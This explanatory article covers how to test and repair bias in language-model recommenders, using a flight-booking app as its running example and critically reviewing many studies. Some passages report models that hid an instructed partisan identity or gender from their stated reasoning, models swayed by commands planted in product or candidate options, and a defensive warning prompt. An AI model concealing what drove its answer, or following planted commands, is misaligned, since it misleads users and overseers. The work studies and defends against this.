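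But a model's failure to mention a feature in its reasoning is weak evidence that the feature had no influence. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to political statements as a Republican and to hide this identity. The model never mentioned the identity in its reasoning, yet the instruction raised its rate of agreement by 23 percentage points.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, more directly compare the reasons a model gives with the facts that affect its answers. A helper model lists the facts in a question and edits each one. The researchers then measure how much each edit changes the tested model's answers and how often its explanations cite that fact. They score the explanations by the correlation between these two measures.

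In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the younger candidate 74% of the time. With the genders swapped, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, 30% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

An automated investigator may also struggle to find biases that the reasoning leaves out. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have a known bias in medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They trained the copies only on answers, so the training did not teach them to mention or hide the bias in their reasoning. Another model then read ten biased answers from each copy, asked that copy questions and tried to identify the bias.

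The investigator did better on copies where the bias came up more often in the reasoning (a correlation of 0.79 across 163 copies). Part of this correlation may come from differences between the three planted biases, since race was the easiest to find and age the hardest. The result is still a reason to use matched pairs rather than rely on an investigator's conversation with the model, because a matched pair can expose a bias even when the model's text contains no mention of it.

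### Start from mistakes or everyday situations

O3 can suggest only biases that it can infer from the inputs. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a search that uses the tested model's mistakes instead. The search is designed for models that judge which of two answers is better. It starts from known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and edits the answers to trigger them. A second model analyzes the results and proposes new biases, and the search keeps those that further edits confirm.

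The flight app could use a similar search on near ties, where one flight is slightly better and is therefore the right answer. The second model could look for what the wrongly chosen flights have in common. It might find a pattern in the flight descriptions that no one would have guessed from the travel requests.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for new situations instead of new features. The researchers generated choices about shopping, childcare and other daily activities from a survey of how Americans spend their time. GPT-5.4 then made each choice while playing people who differed in race, gender or political views. The researchers tested 804 combinations of activity and attribute and collected 506 cases in which the model chose differently for different groups.

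That number is hard to interpret because the model could rewrite a situation up to three times if it showed no significant difference, and the researchers did not correct for the repeated attempts. With four chances at the 5% threshold, up to about 150 of the 804 combinations could show a significant difference by chance, even if no group differences existed. Chance could therefore explain a substantial number of the cases, but not all of them.

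A language model also gave each invented person a background, a personality and preferences, so it could have introduced stereotypes before GPT-5.4 made any choices. A stricter test would match people across groups by giving them the same background. GPT-5.4 also made its choices in the role of each person, so each finding needs a separate test before it counts as a bias in recommendations to users.

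Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people which cases most deserved review. Some participants accepted differences that fitted their own stereotypes. For example, when female characters were more likely to sound an alarm on meeting a stranger, one participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful, but another found it realistic. So popular judgement can help reviewers decide which cases to examine first, but it is a poor way to rule cases out.

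### Extend the search to ranked lists

Arcuschin and colleagues say that their method could work for recommendations if the tester replaced the yes/no decision with another measurement. For the flight app, this could be the average price of the recommended tickets, or the position of the cheapest one. If s is that score, the effect of a feature on request i is

dᵢ = s(list with the feature) − s(list without it)

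The average of dᵢ over all requests gives the size and direction of the shift. If yes scores 1 and no scores 0, this average is the difference in approval rates. To check whether chance could explain it, the tester can randomly reverse the signs of the differences thousands of times and count how often the new average is at least as large as the original. The tester should choose the score in advance.

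Matton and colleagues use a measure that works for a single choice among any number of options. If P(y) is the chance of choosing option y before the edit and P′(y) the chance afterwards, the size of the change is

D = Σ P′(y) log[P′(y) / P(y)]

For the nursing candidates, D is about 0.42, and it would be zero if the swap had no effect. Like the flip rate, D does not capture direction, so the tester also needs to report which options gained.

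Checking the reasoning is harder with lists. In a yes/no task, the tester can read the reasoning where the decision changed, but a long list can change a little in almost every pair of prompts. The tester could read the reasoning only for pairs whose scores differ by more than reruns of the same prompt usually do. If the app explains each flight separately, the tester should check the explanations for the flights that changed position in the list.

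Free-form answers need another step, because the model may recommend products in a paragraph instead of a numbered list. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) convert such answers into standardised lists of top choices. Using more than 2,000 questions, they found that Gemini and GPT clearly favoured American brands and cultural choices, while DeepSeek was more balanced. The automated search could score lists made this way.

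If the feature being tested is part of the options, comparing options that are otherwise identical may not reveal a bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, their five models tied every set of four applications that differed only in name. The models also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties weren't specific to race.

The researchers therefore also used applications of four different quality levels. They rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level and in each position on the list. A group's average rank shows whether the models favour it, even though no prompt contains a matched pair. In hiring, this design ruled out a penalty for Black applicants larger than about 0.05 positions in the ranking.

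The rotation also matters because being listed first raised candidates by about 0.11 positions, at least as much as any demographic difference in the study. To check the design's sensitivity, Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the triage test could easily miss a bias of that size.

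## Try instructions and limits on information first

Once a test shows that a feature affects the recommendation, the operator can often try a fix without changing the model. If the flight app offers surgeons more expensive tickets, its operator can tell the model to ignore occupation or stop sending it that information. Both changes are easy to try and to undo.

### Decide whether the feature may ever count

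The choice between an instruction and a limit on information depends on whether the feature should ever affect a recommendation. An applicant's race should never decide who gets an interview, so a screening model doesn't need that information. A traveller's wealth might reasonably matter when they ask for a comfortable seat, but not when they ask for the cheapest one. Hiding it would prevent both uses, so an instruction about when to consider it may suit the app better. A bestseller label is useful evidence if it is true, so the best repair may be for the shop to check it before the model reads it.

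### Tell the model to be fair

*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested three anti-bias instructions on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The first told the model to act as an unbiased recommender that does not discriminate. The second asked it to reflect on possible biases and be fair to every group. The third told it to be fair with respect to a named attribute, such as gender.

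In each domain, jobs and news, the models recommended five items to each of 300 users, based on ten items from the user's history. The neutral prompt used "this user". Other versions used "her", "him" or "them", or a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". As in FaiRLLM, the unfairness score is the gap in similarity between the groups whose lists were most and least like the neutral list. The table gives this gap for jobs, using Jaccard similarity.

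| Model | Attribute | No instruction | Unbiased role | Reflect on bias | Attribute named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Gender | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Gemma 2 | Age | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.1 | Gender | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 | Age | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Mistral | Gender | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| Mistral | Age | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |

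The instructions reduced the age gap in eight of nine cases but widened the gender gap in seven of nine. The age gaps started much larger, so there was more to reduce. Some age gaps may also have been appropriate, since a college student and a senior citizen could want different jobs.

The paper's headline result, a 74% reduction, comes from instructing Llama to reflect on bias when recommending jobs for different age groups. This result uses another measure, the standard deviation of the groups' similarity scores, which fell from 0.208 to 0.054. Those scores count only job titles that match exactly. When Rotar and colleagues compared the titles' meanings instead, the same instruction reduced the standard deviation by about half, from 0.151 to 0.076.

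A small gap can also be misleading. For news, the age gap was close to zero even without an instruction, because every age group's list had almost nothing in common with the neutral one. So testers should report the average similarity as well as the gap.

The instructions mostly had little effect on accuracy, measured by comparing the recommended items with ones the user had chosen. Llama was the exception. One instruction lowered its accuracy on jobs from 0.419 to 0.341 for the neutral user. According to the text, this was the unbiased role, but the table's column labels point to the instruction to reflect on bias. The text is probably right, because its description of the news results also fits the table only if the labels are in the wrong order. If so, the instruction behind the 74% gain lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 to 13% for the four age roles.

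Naming the attribute sometimes caused overcorrection. When the news prompt said "her" and asked for fairness on gender, the models recommended disproportionately many stories about women, such as women's sports. The lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed. Mentioning gender may have made the models give it more weight. Instructions can also fail once a prompt becomes more realistic, as they did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, even though every prompt warned against discrimination.

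### Warn the model about particular cues

An operator who knows which cues bias a model can write a more specific warning. Tang and colleagues added a system prompt that told GPT-4o to check claims of authority, resist popular opinion and brand names, ignore the order of the options, treat embedded commands only as information, and disregard irrelevant details. The table shows how much each cue changed GPT-4o's accuracy, in percentage points, with and without the warning.

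| Task | Cue added to a weaker option | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Planted command | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| Papers | Prestige | −10.0 | −3.5 |
| Papers | Popularity | −8.0 | −4.5 |
| Hiring | Planted command | −20.5 | +0.5 |
| Hiring | Endorsement | −8.5 | −2.0 |
| Hiring | Prestigious background | −10.0 | −1.0 |
| Shopping | Planted command | −12.5 | −1.5 |
| Shopping | Invented brand prestige | −8.5 | −4.5 |
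| Shopping | Popularity | −19.5 | −8.5 |

The warning helped in all nine cases, but popularity labels still lowered the model's accuracy in shopping by 8.5 points. The warning also seemed to stop planted commands from reducing accuracy in hiring, but that result is doubtful. Even with the warning, the command made the model choose the promoted candidate 8.5 points more often. Accuracy could have held steady only if the model would otherwise have chosen other weak candidates in those cases. But the paper also reports that only 8.5% of all choices changed, which is slightly too few for both figures to be right.

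The warning also describes the cues used in the test, so these results don't show that it would protect against new ones. Tang and colleagues didn't test it on true claims either. A model that distrusts every endorsement might pass this test but overlook a candidate whose endorsement is real. An operator could check for this by also adding the cues to the best option and telling the model which cues the shop or employer has verified.

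### Rewrite the request

Testers can also change the user's wording before it reaches the model. In *Exposing the Biased Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models in Explainable Recommender Systems*, Chen, Ma and colleagues trained four older open models to write unusually persuasive explanations for one product, such as a shampoo. GPT-3.5 then simulated shoppers with a purchase history. The explanations led 20 to 50% of these simulated shoppers to choose the promoted product over the one they would have bought.

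The defence is a small second model that rephrases each query. The researchers trained it by trial and error to minimise

R(y) + β D(new, original)

Here R(y) is the persuasiveness of the explanation y that the recommender writes after reading the rephrased query. D measures how far the rewriter has moved from its original behaviour, and β sets the weight of D. The second term is meant to stop the rewriter from changing what the shopper asked for.

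Rephrasing reduced choices of the promoted product by 33 to 68%, depending on the model and product. Telling the recommender to avoid biased explanations reduced them by only 0 to 10%, and adding "think step by step" increased the reduction to 13 to 34%. These must be relative reductions, since at most half of the shoppers had switched to the promoted product without these measures. If half had switched, a 68% reduction would still leave 16% choosing it.

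This result is promising for a planted bias in persuasive writing, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary recommendation bias. Chen and colleagues trained the rewriter to make explanations less persuasive, and the results don't show whether explanations for other products also became less useful. The shoppers were also simulated. GPT-3.5 matched ten volunteers' judgments of persuasiveness better than five other models did, but on average it identified only about half of the cases in each of the volunteers' categories.

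### Compare an instruction with real ignorance

If an instruction to ignore race worked perfectly, the model would answer as if it had never seen the person's race. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 65 yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, for eight combinations of race and gender, plus a blinded version of each decision that mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between a model's answers to the full and blinded versions, in log-odds of a yes.

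| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, although the gaps between groups mostly shrank. An instruction can make a model treat groups more equally while also changing its decisions about everyone. For instance, both models became more likely to answer yes when told to ignore race and gender. A lender that measured only the gap between groups would miss that it was approving more loans.

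The distances don't show how many decisions changed. A fall in log-odds from 8 to 4 is large, but the chance of a yes stays above 98%. Some of the shift may also come from adding any extra text to the prompt. Testing an irrelevant instruction of the same length would help to measure this effect.

Christian and Mazor got much better results by showing the model the answer of a copy that had read only the blinded version. Both models mostly adopted that answer, and their decisions no longer significantly favoured any group. But the models were unreliable at setting this up themselves. When GPT-4.1 had to ignore race and gender, or imagine not knowing them, and could consult a copy, it did so in only 24 to 35% of cases. Between 18 and 33% of its requests to the copy still contained gendered pronouns. An operator who knows which fields to hide should therefore have an ordinary program remove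 them before the model reads anything.

### Hide one field at a time

*Et Tu, Brute?* tested this kind of removal on its invented travellers and insurance customers. Priyanshu and colleagues blocked one part of the profile at a time, so requests for it returned only a notice that access was restricted. The table shows the price gap between wealthy and low-income users in dollars, or dollars per month for insurance.

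| Model | Product | Nothing hidden | Finances hidden | Employment hidden | Neighbourhood hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Flights | 92 | −1 | 123 | 99 |
| GPT-5.5 | Insurance | 122 | −14 | 171 | 131 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Flights | 198 | 4 | 224 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Insurance | 284 | −9 | 317 | 317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flights | 177 | 17 | 197 | 178 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Insurance | 217 | −3 | 246 | 236 |

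Hiding finances cut these models' flight gaps from $92–198 to between −$1 and $17. Across all 13 models, the remaining gaps ranged from −$11 to $17. Hiding employment widened the gaps for these three models, raising GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. But it reduced GPT-5-mini's insurance gap from $124 to $105.

The increase makes sense because the profiles, like the emails, varied wealth and job independently, so half of each wealth group had senior jobs and half had hourly or entry-level ones. Hiding employment left less information that could contradict the financial field.

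The same design made it almost certain that hiding finances would close the gap. Both groups had the same mix of jobs, health, life events and neighbourhoods, so the model could not infer from the rest of the profiles which group was wealthier. Among real customers, executives are richer than hourly workers on average, so a model can use a customer's job as a proxy for their hidden finances.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of wealthy users who are executives, b the share of low-income users who are, and e the extra price that the model recommends to executives when finances are hidden. The gap that returns through employment is

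(a − b) × e

If the shares are 80% and 10% and the extra price is $100, a $70 gap returns. In the experiment, both shares were 50%, so this gap would be zero however strongly the model favoured executives. Priyanshu and colleagues are probably right that hiding one field isn't enough, but their blocking results can't show that a model reconstructs wealth from the other fields. Their email tests, in which the models inferred wealth without a profile, are better evidence. A direct test would hide the financial field from users with realistic combinations of job, neighbourhood and income, with and without access to their inboxes.

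### Look for proxies in what remains

Résumés contain many proxies besides the colleges that Karvonen and Marks tested. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and a gender. The models they tested identified ethnic group and gender almost perfectly. Across 18 models, the versions suggesting Chinese men ranked highest on average, and those suggesting Malay and Indian women were among the lowest.

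When languages were the only added detail left, Gemini 3 Flash could still identify ethnicity, but it did little better on gender than it had with no added details. The researchers always removed languages last, so they didn't test whether deleting languages alone would hide ethnicity. It might not, since a résumé could still mention volunteering at a mosque. Deleting every such detail could also remove useful information, since a robotics club may be relevant to an engineering job.

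Descriptions of a candidate's work raise the same difficulty. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The average estimate was 1 to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The rest came from wording the researchers had added, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Removing names would not remove that part of the gap, though some of it may be reasonable because the phrases also describe different work.

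A tester can check a redacted prompt for remaining proxies by asking a model to guess the hidden attribute from it. An accurate guess shows that a proxy remains, but not that it affects the recommendation. A cue such as dialect can also change the advice even when the model guesses poorly, as Tonneau and colleagues found. The tester therefore still has to vary the suspected proxy in matched pairs.

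### Choose a repair and a retest

If a feature should never affect the recommendation and the task can be done without it, withholding it is the better first choice. Listing the fields the model may see is safer than listing those it may not. The flight app could send only the destination, the deadline and the user's stated preferences, and withhold the inbox and the rest of the profile. If the feature should sometimes affect the recommendation, the operator needs an instruction, preferably one whose result a program can check. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, "under $200" worked better than "cheapest". A user's request for the cheapest acceptable flight removed nearly all sponsored recommendations from the models that Maier and colleagues tested.

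The retest can create a false bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons of paired résumés in which forcing the model to pick a winner produced a ratio of 0.39 between groups' selection rates, where 1 would mean equal rates. The forced choice and the order of the résumés caused this gap, rather than a real preference between groups. A retest should therefore allow ties and show each pair in both orders.

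| Repair | What it suits | How failure shows | Retest that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction to be fair | A feature that sometimes counts, as a first attempt | The gap widens, or recommendations change for everyone | Repeat the matched pairs and compare accuracy and approval rates with those of a blinded prompt |
| Warning about a named feature or cue | A known cue that the operator can't remove | The model overcorrects, or falls for a cue that the warning doesn't mention | Measure the direction of the shift, then try new cues and verified claims |
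| Fixed rule, such as a price limit | Requests with a right answer | The model breaks the rule more often for one group | Have a program check each recommendation against the rule, group by group |
| Rewriting the request | Faults that depend on the user's wording | The rewrite drops a requirement, or explanations get worse for every option | Compare the requirements before and after, and score the options that nobody promoted |
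| Hiding one field | A feature that should never count and has few proxies | The gap returns through a job, a college or an email | Use realistic profiles, then vary each suspected proxy |
| Consulting a blinded copy | Free text in which the feature appears in many places | Pronouns or other clues remain, or the model overrules the copy | Search the redacted text for clues and compare the final answer with the copy's |

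## Repair the model by training or editing, then test again

If instructions fail and the operator can't hide the feature, another option is to train or edit the model. Training permanently adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. Editing leaves the weights alone and alters the numbers the model computes as it reads each prompt. Outsiders can edit only open models, because editing requires access to these computed numbers.

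### Turn matched pairs into training examples

A developer can train the model on a matched pair of prompts by giving both the same target answer. Suppose a surgeon and a caretaker both ask for the cheapest flight that lands by noon, and that flight costs $210. The developer sets the $210 flight as the target for both prompts and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. After training on thousands of such pairs, with different trips and occupations, the model should stop using occupation when someone asks for the cheapest fare.

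Choosing the target is harder when no program can work out the right answer. A developer could use the model's own answer to a prompt that leaves the occupation out. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that this assumes that such a prompt exists and that the model answers it well. The neutral answer may also suit one group better than others, as Kantharuban and colleagues' tests suggested.

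Salimian and colleagues avoid this problem by training models to decline. They start with questions about stereotypes, such as which of two groups is more dishonest, and write six variants of each:

1. Say that the question is purely hypothetical.
2. Say that it comes from academic curiosity.
3. Ask the model to assume that both groups are in identical circumstances.
4. Put a related sentence from a general question-and-answer dataset in front of it.
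5. Turn the attribute around, for example from "do drugs" to "don't avoid drug use".
6. Swap the order of the two groups.

Claude 3 Opus then checks that each variant is still the same request. It rejected 41 of 534 sampled variants, mostly because reversing the attribute had changed the meaning.

The training set pairs each of 2,695 prompts, made up of 385 questions and their variants, with one of three fixed answers: "No", "I can't answer that" or "It's not fair to say that". The researchers added 2,695 ordinary factual questions so that the models could still answer such questions after training. They then tested three models on 385 new questions and their variants.

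| Model | Unbiased answers before | Unbiased answers after | Ordinary questions correct before | Ordinary questions correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 88.9% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.0% | 88.8% | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54.9% | 87.6% | 45.8% | 44.4% |

None of the drops on ordinary questions was statistically significant. Putting seven examples in the prompt instead of training the model was much less reliable. It raised the DeepSeek model's score to 61.0% but lowered the two Llama models' scores to 40.8% and 68.8%. Training worked better for some topics than others. On questions about age, it raised Llama 3.1's score from 15.6% to only 61.0%.

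The models may have learned to refuse every question that compares two groups, which is narrower than learning fairness. A model that did this could still score well, because declining was always correct and the new test questions used the same three templates and six variants as the training questions. The ordinary questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because they don't compare social groups. A question such as "Who is more likely to get breast cancer, men or women?" would, because it has a factual answer.

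Declining to answer is also a poor repair for a recommender, since employers still need a shortlist and travellers a flight. The six variants are easier to reuse than the answers. For example, a developer could apply the first four to flight requests and keep the right flight as the target answer.

### Reward equally good answers

Demir and colleagues' method doesn't need a target answer. It starts from reinforcement learning, a standard step in making chatbots helpful. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a second model, the reward model, scores them. Training then makes the answers that score above the average for their prompt more likely.

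Their dataset has 2,582 matched pairs that differ in race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). Language models wrote the pairs and labelled them, following a policy that the team developed with domain experts:

- In 1,737 pairs, the two people should get the same advice. One example is cooking instructions.
- In 379 pairs, the answer should differ, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers.
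- In 466 pairs, either approach is acceptable, as with advice before a blind date.

The team first trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made its answers more helpful but also widened the differences between groups. Of the five training methods the team compared, this one ended with the largest gap on yes/no decisions such as loan approvals. When asked how to help a Black grandmother find a Medicare plan, the resulting model suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator", but it gave general advice for a White grandmother.

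The reward model explains part of this. Demir and colleagues had it score identical answers under prompts that differed only in race or gender. It scored the White version higher 69% of the time and the male version higher 74% of the time. A fixed preference like this doesn't affect training, because training compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave a small bonus to answers that the language model had written for the prompt being scored, which encourages the language model to tailor its answers to each group.

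The repair adds a penalty when the two prompts in a pair earn different average rewards, μ and μ′:

penalty = ½(μ − μ′)²

In practice, training adjusts the reward for each answer. For the prompt with the higher average, the adjustment is

−α × (gap between the averages) × (this answer's score − average score of the other answers to the same prompt)

The sign is positive for the prompt with the lower average. Suppose answers to a man's question average 8, answers to a woman's average 6, and α is 0.1, the value used in the study. An answer to the man that scores 10 loses 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, and an answer to the woman that scores 8 gains 0.4. Training therefore puts more weight on improving answers to the woman until the averages meet.

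The gap between 8 and 6 might exist only because the reward model gives higher scores to answers to men's prompts. The most successful version removes this problem by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. A program swaps the gendered words in the man's answers, so that "he" becomes "she", and the reward model scores them under the woman's prompt, along with the woman's own answers. The process is then repeated with the woman's answers swapped and scored under the man's prompt.

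Language models acting as judges gave this version the highest scores for treating groups alike. The differences grew more slowly in this version, but no method kept the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. That is a demanding comparison, because the original model was even-handed but not very helpful.

Multiple-choice tests missed some of the bias that remained after training. One method trained the model to predict similar next words for both groups, and the model did well on those tests. But in free text, it told a White person that race has no bearing on saving money and referred a Black person to Black-led institutions and churches. Another method averaged each answer's reward under the two prompts. That model gave a man a neutral comparison of mortgages but told a woman that a fixed rate was the safer choice, a difference that a yes/no test could easily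 miss.

The judges' scores are fairly weak evidence, though. Each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine what the other person would have received. On the starting model's answers, the three judges gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were near the top of the scale, so much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Showing the judges both answers side by side would have been a more direct test.

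Demir and colleagues separately tested cases where demographics matter. They trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the new reward only to pairs that should get the same answer. When the answer should depend on race or gender, the judges rated the repaired model's answers about as highly as the starting model's, while ordinary training lowered the ratings. But the model from the most successful method answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the facts or the law called for different treatment. Its gap on yes/no decisions also ended up as large as after ordinary training. The paper's suggestion that the model learns when demographics matter is therefore optimistic.

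The experiment used one four-billion-parameter model and didn't test ranked lists. The word-swapping program leaves names unchanged, so a recruiter would need a different version for résumés.

### Edit the model's internal signals

Karvonen and Marks change what happens inside the model while it reads. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. If changing a candidate's race tends to move these activations in one direction, a program can cancel the movement. The method has four steps at each layer:

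1. Run the model on invented decisions about people of two races, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction between the groups, and scale it to length 1. Call this direction u.
3. Find each average's position along u. The midpoint between the two positions is b.
4. As the model processes a real résumé, move every activation v to position b along u and leave the rest of it unchanged:

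v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results gives v · u, the position of v along u.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the group averages were (4, 3) and (12, 9). The difference is (8, 6), which has length 10, so u is (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at positions 5 and 15 along u, and their midpoint is 10.

The same résumé under two names produces the activations (11, 12) and (3, 6), whose positions along the edited direction are 16 and 6. The edit moves the first back by 6 and the second forward by 4, so both end at (6.2, 8.4) and the later layers process the two résumés identically. If the second name had also moved the activation in another direction, that difference would have remained.

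The real method also divides each number in the direction by its standard deviation before scaling, and repeats the edit for gender. Moving activations to the midpoint was safer than moving them to zero, which severely impaired the Gemma 3 models when Karvonen and Marks tried it. In the example, position zero lies well outside the range between the two group averages, so the later layers would receive an unusual signal.

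They tested the midpoint edit on their realistic hiring prompts, including a new one with details from General Motors and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, before and after the edit. The figures come from the published acceptance rates, averaged over four anti-discrimination instructions. The last column shows how much the edit lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic and professional subjects.

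| Model | Meta, names | General Motors, names | Meta, colleges | MMLU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 3.7 |

Karvonen and Marks describe the remaining bias as typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. The college results are particularly encouraging because the edit worked on real résumés with college as a proxy for race, even though the directions came from invented scenarios that didn't involve these colleges.

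The 2.5% limit applies only to averages over the four instructions, in which gaps in opposite directions can cancel. With one instruction, Gemma 3 12B favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 8.6 percentage points before the edit and candidates from the other colleges by 4.5 points afterwards. With another, it still accepted women 5.4 points more often than men in the Meta test with names. These results for single instructions are noisy, since 4.5 points is only ten of the 222 applications in each group.

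The edit also changed how many people got interviews. In the Meta test with names, Gemma 3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of all candidates after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the two rates could have been equalised without raising them above both original rates. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient as well as more even-handed. MMLU doesn't measure whether the extra interviews went to good candidates.

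### Check the recommendations as well as the internals

A similar edit had a much worse result in a study of recommendation lists. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, introduce FairGap, a benchmark that measures changes inside a model and in its recommendations. They gave six open models the titles a user had liked and asked for ten more films, books or games. The prompts came in matched pairs that differed in one sentence about the user's gender, age or race, such as "The user is a woman" and "The user is a man".

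The output measure is one minus the rank-biased overlap of the two lists, with a weight of 0.9. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no titles in common. (The formula as printed would give 0.35 for identical lists of ten. The paper reports values as low as 0.07, so the researchers presumably rescaled it.)

The internal measure compares the activations at the end of the two prompts, h and h′, at four depths in the model:

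internal shift = Σ weight × [1 − cos(h, h′)]

The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, so a shift of 0 means they do so at every depth. The shift gives more weight to depths where a simple classifier can more easily tell the groups apart.

The two measures were only weakly related. Their average correlation across the six models was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the product type and attribute, so a small internal shift was a poor predictor of whether a user's list would stay the same.

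Lu and colleagues then removed the gender direction from two models. The internal shift fell in all three conditions they measured, by factors of about 1.7, 7.4 and 7.9, but the recommendation lists diverged more than before.

| Model and task | Internal shift before | Internal shift after | Output shift before | Output shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, books | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
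| Qwen2.5 7B, films | 0.0068 | 0.0009 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3 32B, films | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

The paper's summary of these repairs lists three more conditions, but their results after steering are estimates that assume a 7.8-fold fall in the internal shift, so they add no evidence. The summary also recommends rewriting the system prompt, which supposedly lowers the output shift by about 5%. Even in the three measured conditions, the figures for rewriting the prompt exactly match the paper's 5% rule for estimates, so they only weakly support the advice.

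These results show that a smaller internal difference doesn't prove a model has been repaired. Karvonen and Marks's method might still work on lists, because the two experiments differed in nearly every respect.

| | Karvonen and Marks | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether to interview a candidate | Recommend ten titles |
| Edit | Move the position to the midpoint | Move the position to zero |
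| Layers | All | The five that best separate the genders |
| Timing | Every token | Only while the model reads the prompt |
| Result measured | Gap in interview rates, with a direction | Difference between lists, without a direction |

Zeroing is a plausible cause, since it had already damaged the Gemma 3 models in the hiring study. Lu and colleagues don't report whether the edited models' lists still suited the users' tastes, although their benchmark can measure this. If the lists got worse for everyone, a damaged model is the more likely explanation.

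The study also doesn't report how much its outputs differ between reruns of the same prompt or after a neutral rewording. Reruns should rarely differ because the temperature was set to zero, but lists are especially sensitive to small changes because the model writes one title after another, and each title affects the next. Some of the original difference of 0.359 may therefore come from changing a word, regardless of the word's connection to gender.

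A useful control would change "The user is a woman" to "This user is a woman" before and after the edit. If this rewording changed the edited model's lists almost as much as changing the gender did, the edit would have made the model unstable in general. Removing a random direction from the same layers would show whether the result depended on removing the gender direction in particular.

The difference in the last row of the comparison could also reconcile the two results. The hiring gap would be zero if the edited model changed equal numbers of decisions in favour of each group, but a measure without direction would count all of those changes. Likewise, the lists for men and women could diverge more without either group consistently getting more romances or older films. Each study would be easier to interpret if it also reported the kind of measure the other used.

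The internal measure depends on where in the prompt researchers take it. For Llama 8B and gender, the shift was 0.0398 at the words that state the user's gender, 0.0070 at the end of the prompt and 0.00005 when averaged over the whole prompt. A developer should therefore use internal measurements to help explain a result, and judge the repair by the model's recommendations.

### Test the repaired model on what it has not seen

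The retest should start with the prompts that exposed the bias, but success on those is the least informative result, so the developer should also hold back whole types of prompt from training. For example, the developer could train the model on the first four of Salimian and colleagues' variants and save the other two for the retest. If the flight app's training prompts state the user's occupation, the retest prompts should convey it through emails, employers or professional jargon.

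The prompts should also match those used in the real service. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after they added company details, so a model that passes with a short, plain prompt may still fail with a longer one. For the flight app, the retest should use the operator's actual system prompt, a full list of flights and the usual settings. If the app explains its choices, the tester should compare the explanations too, as the mortgage answers show.

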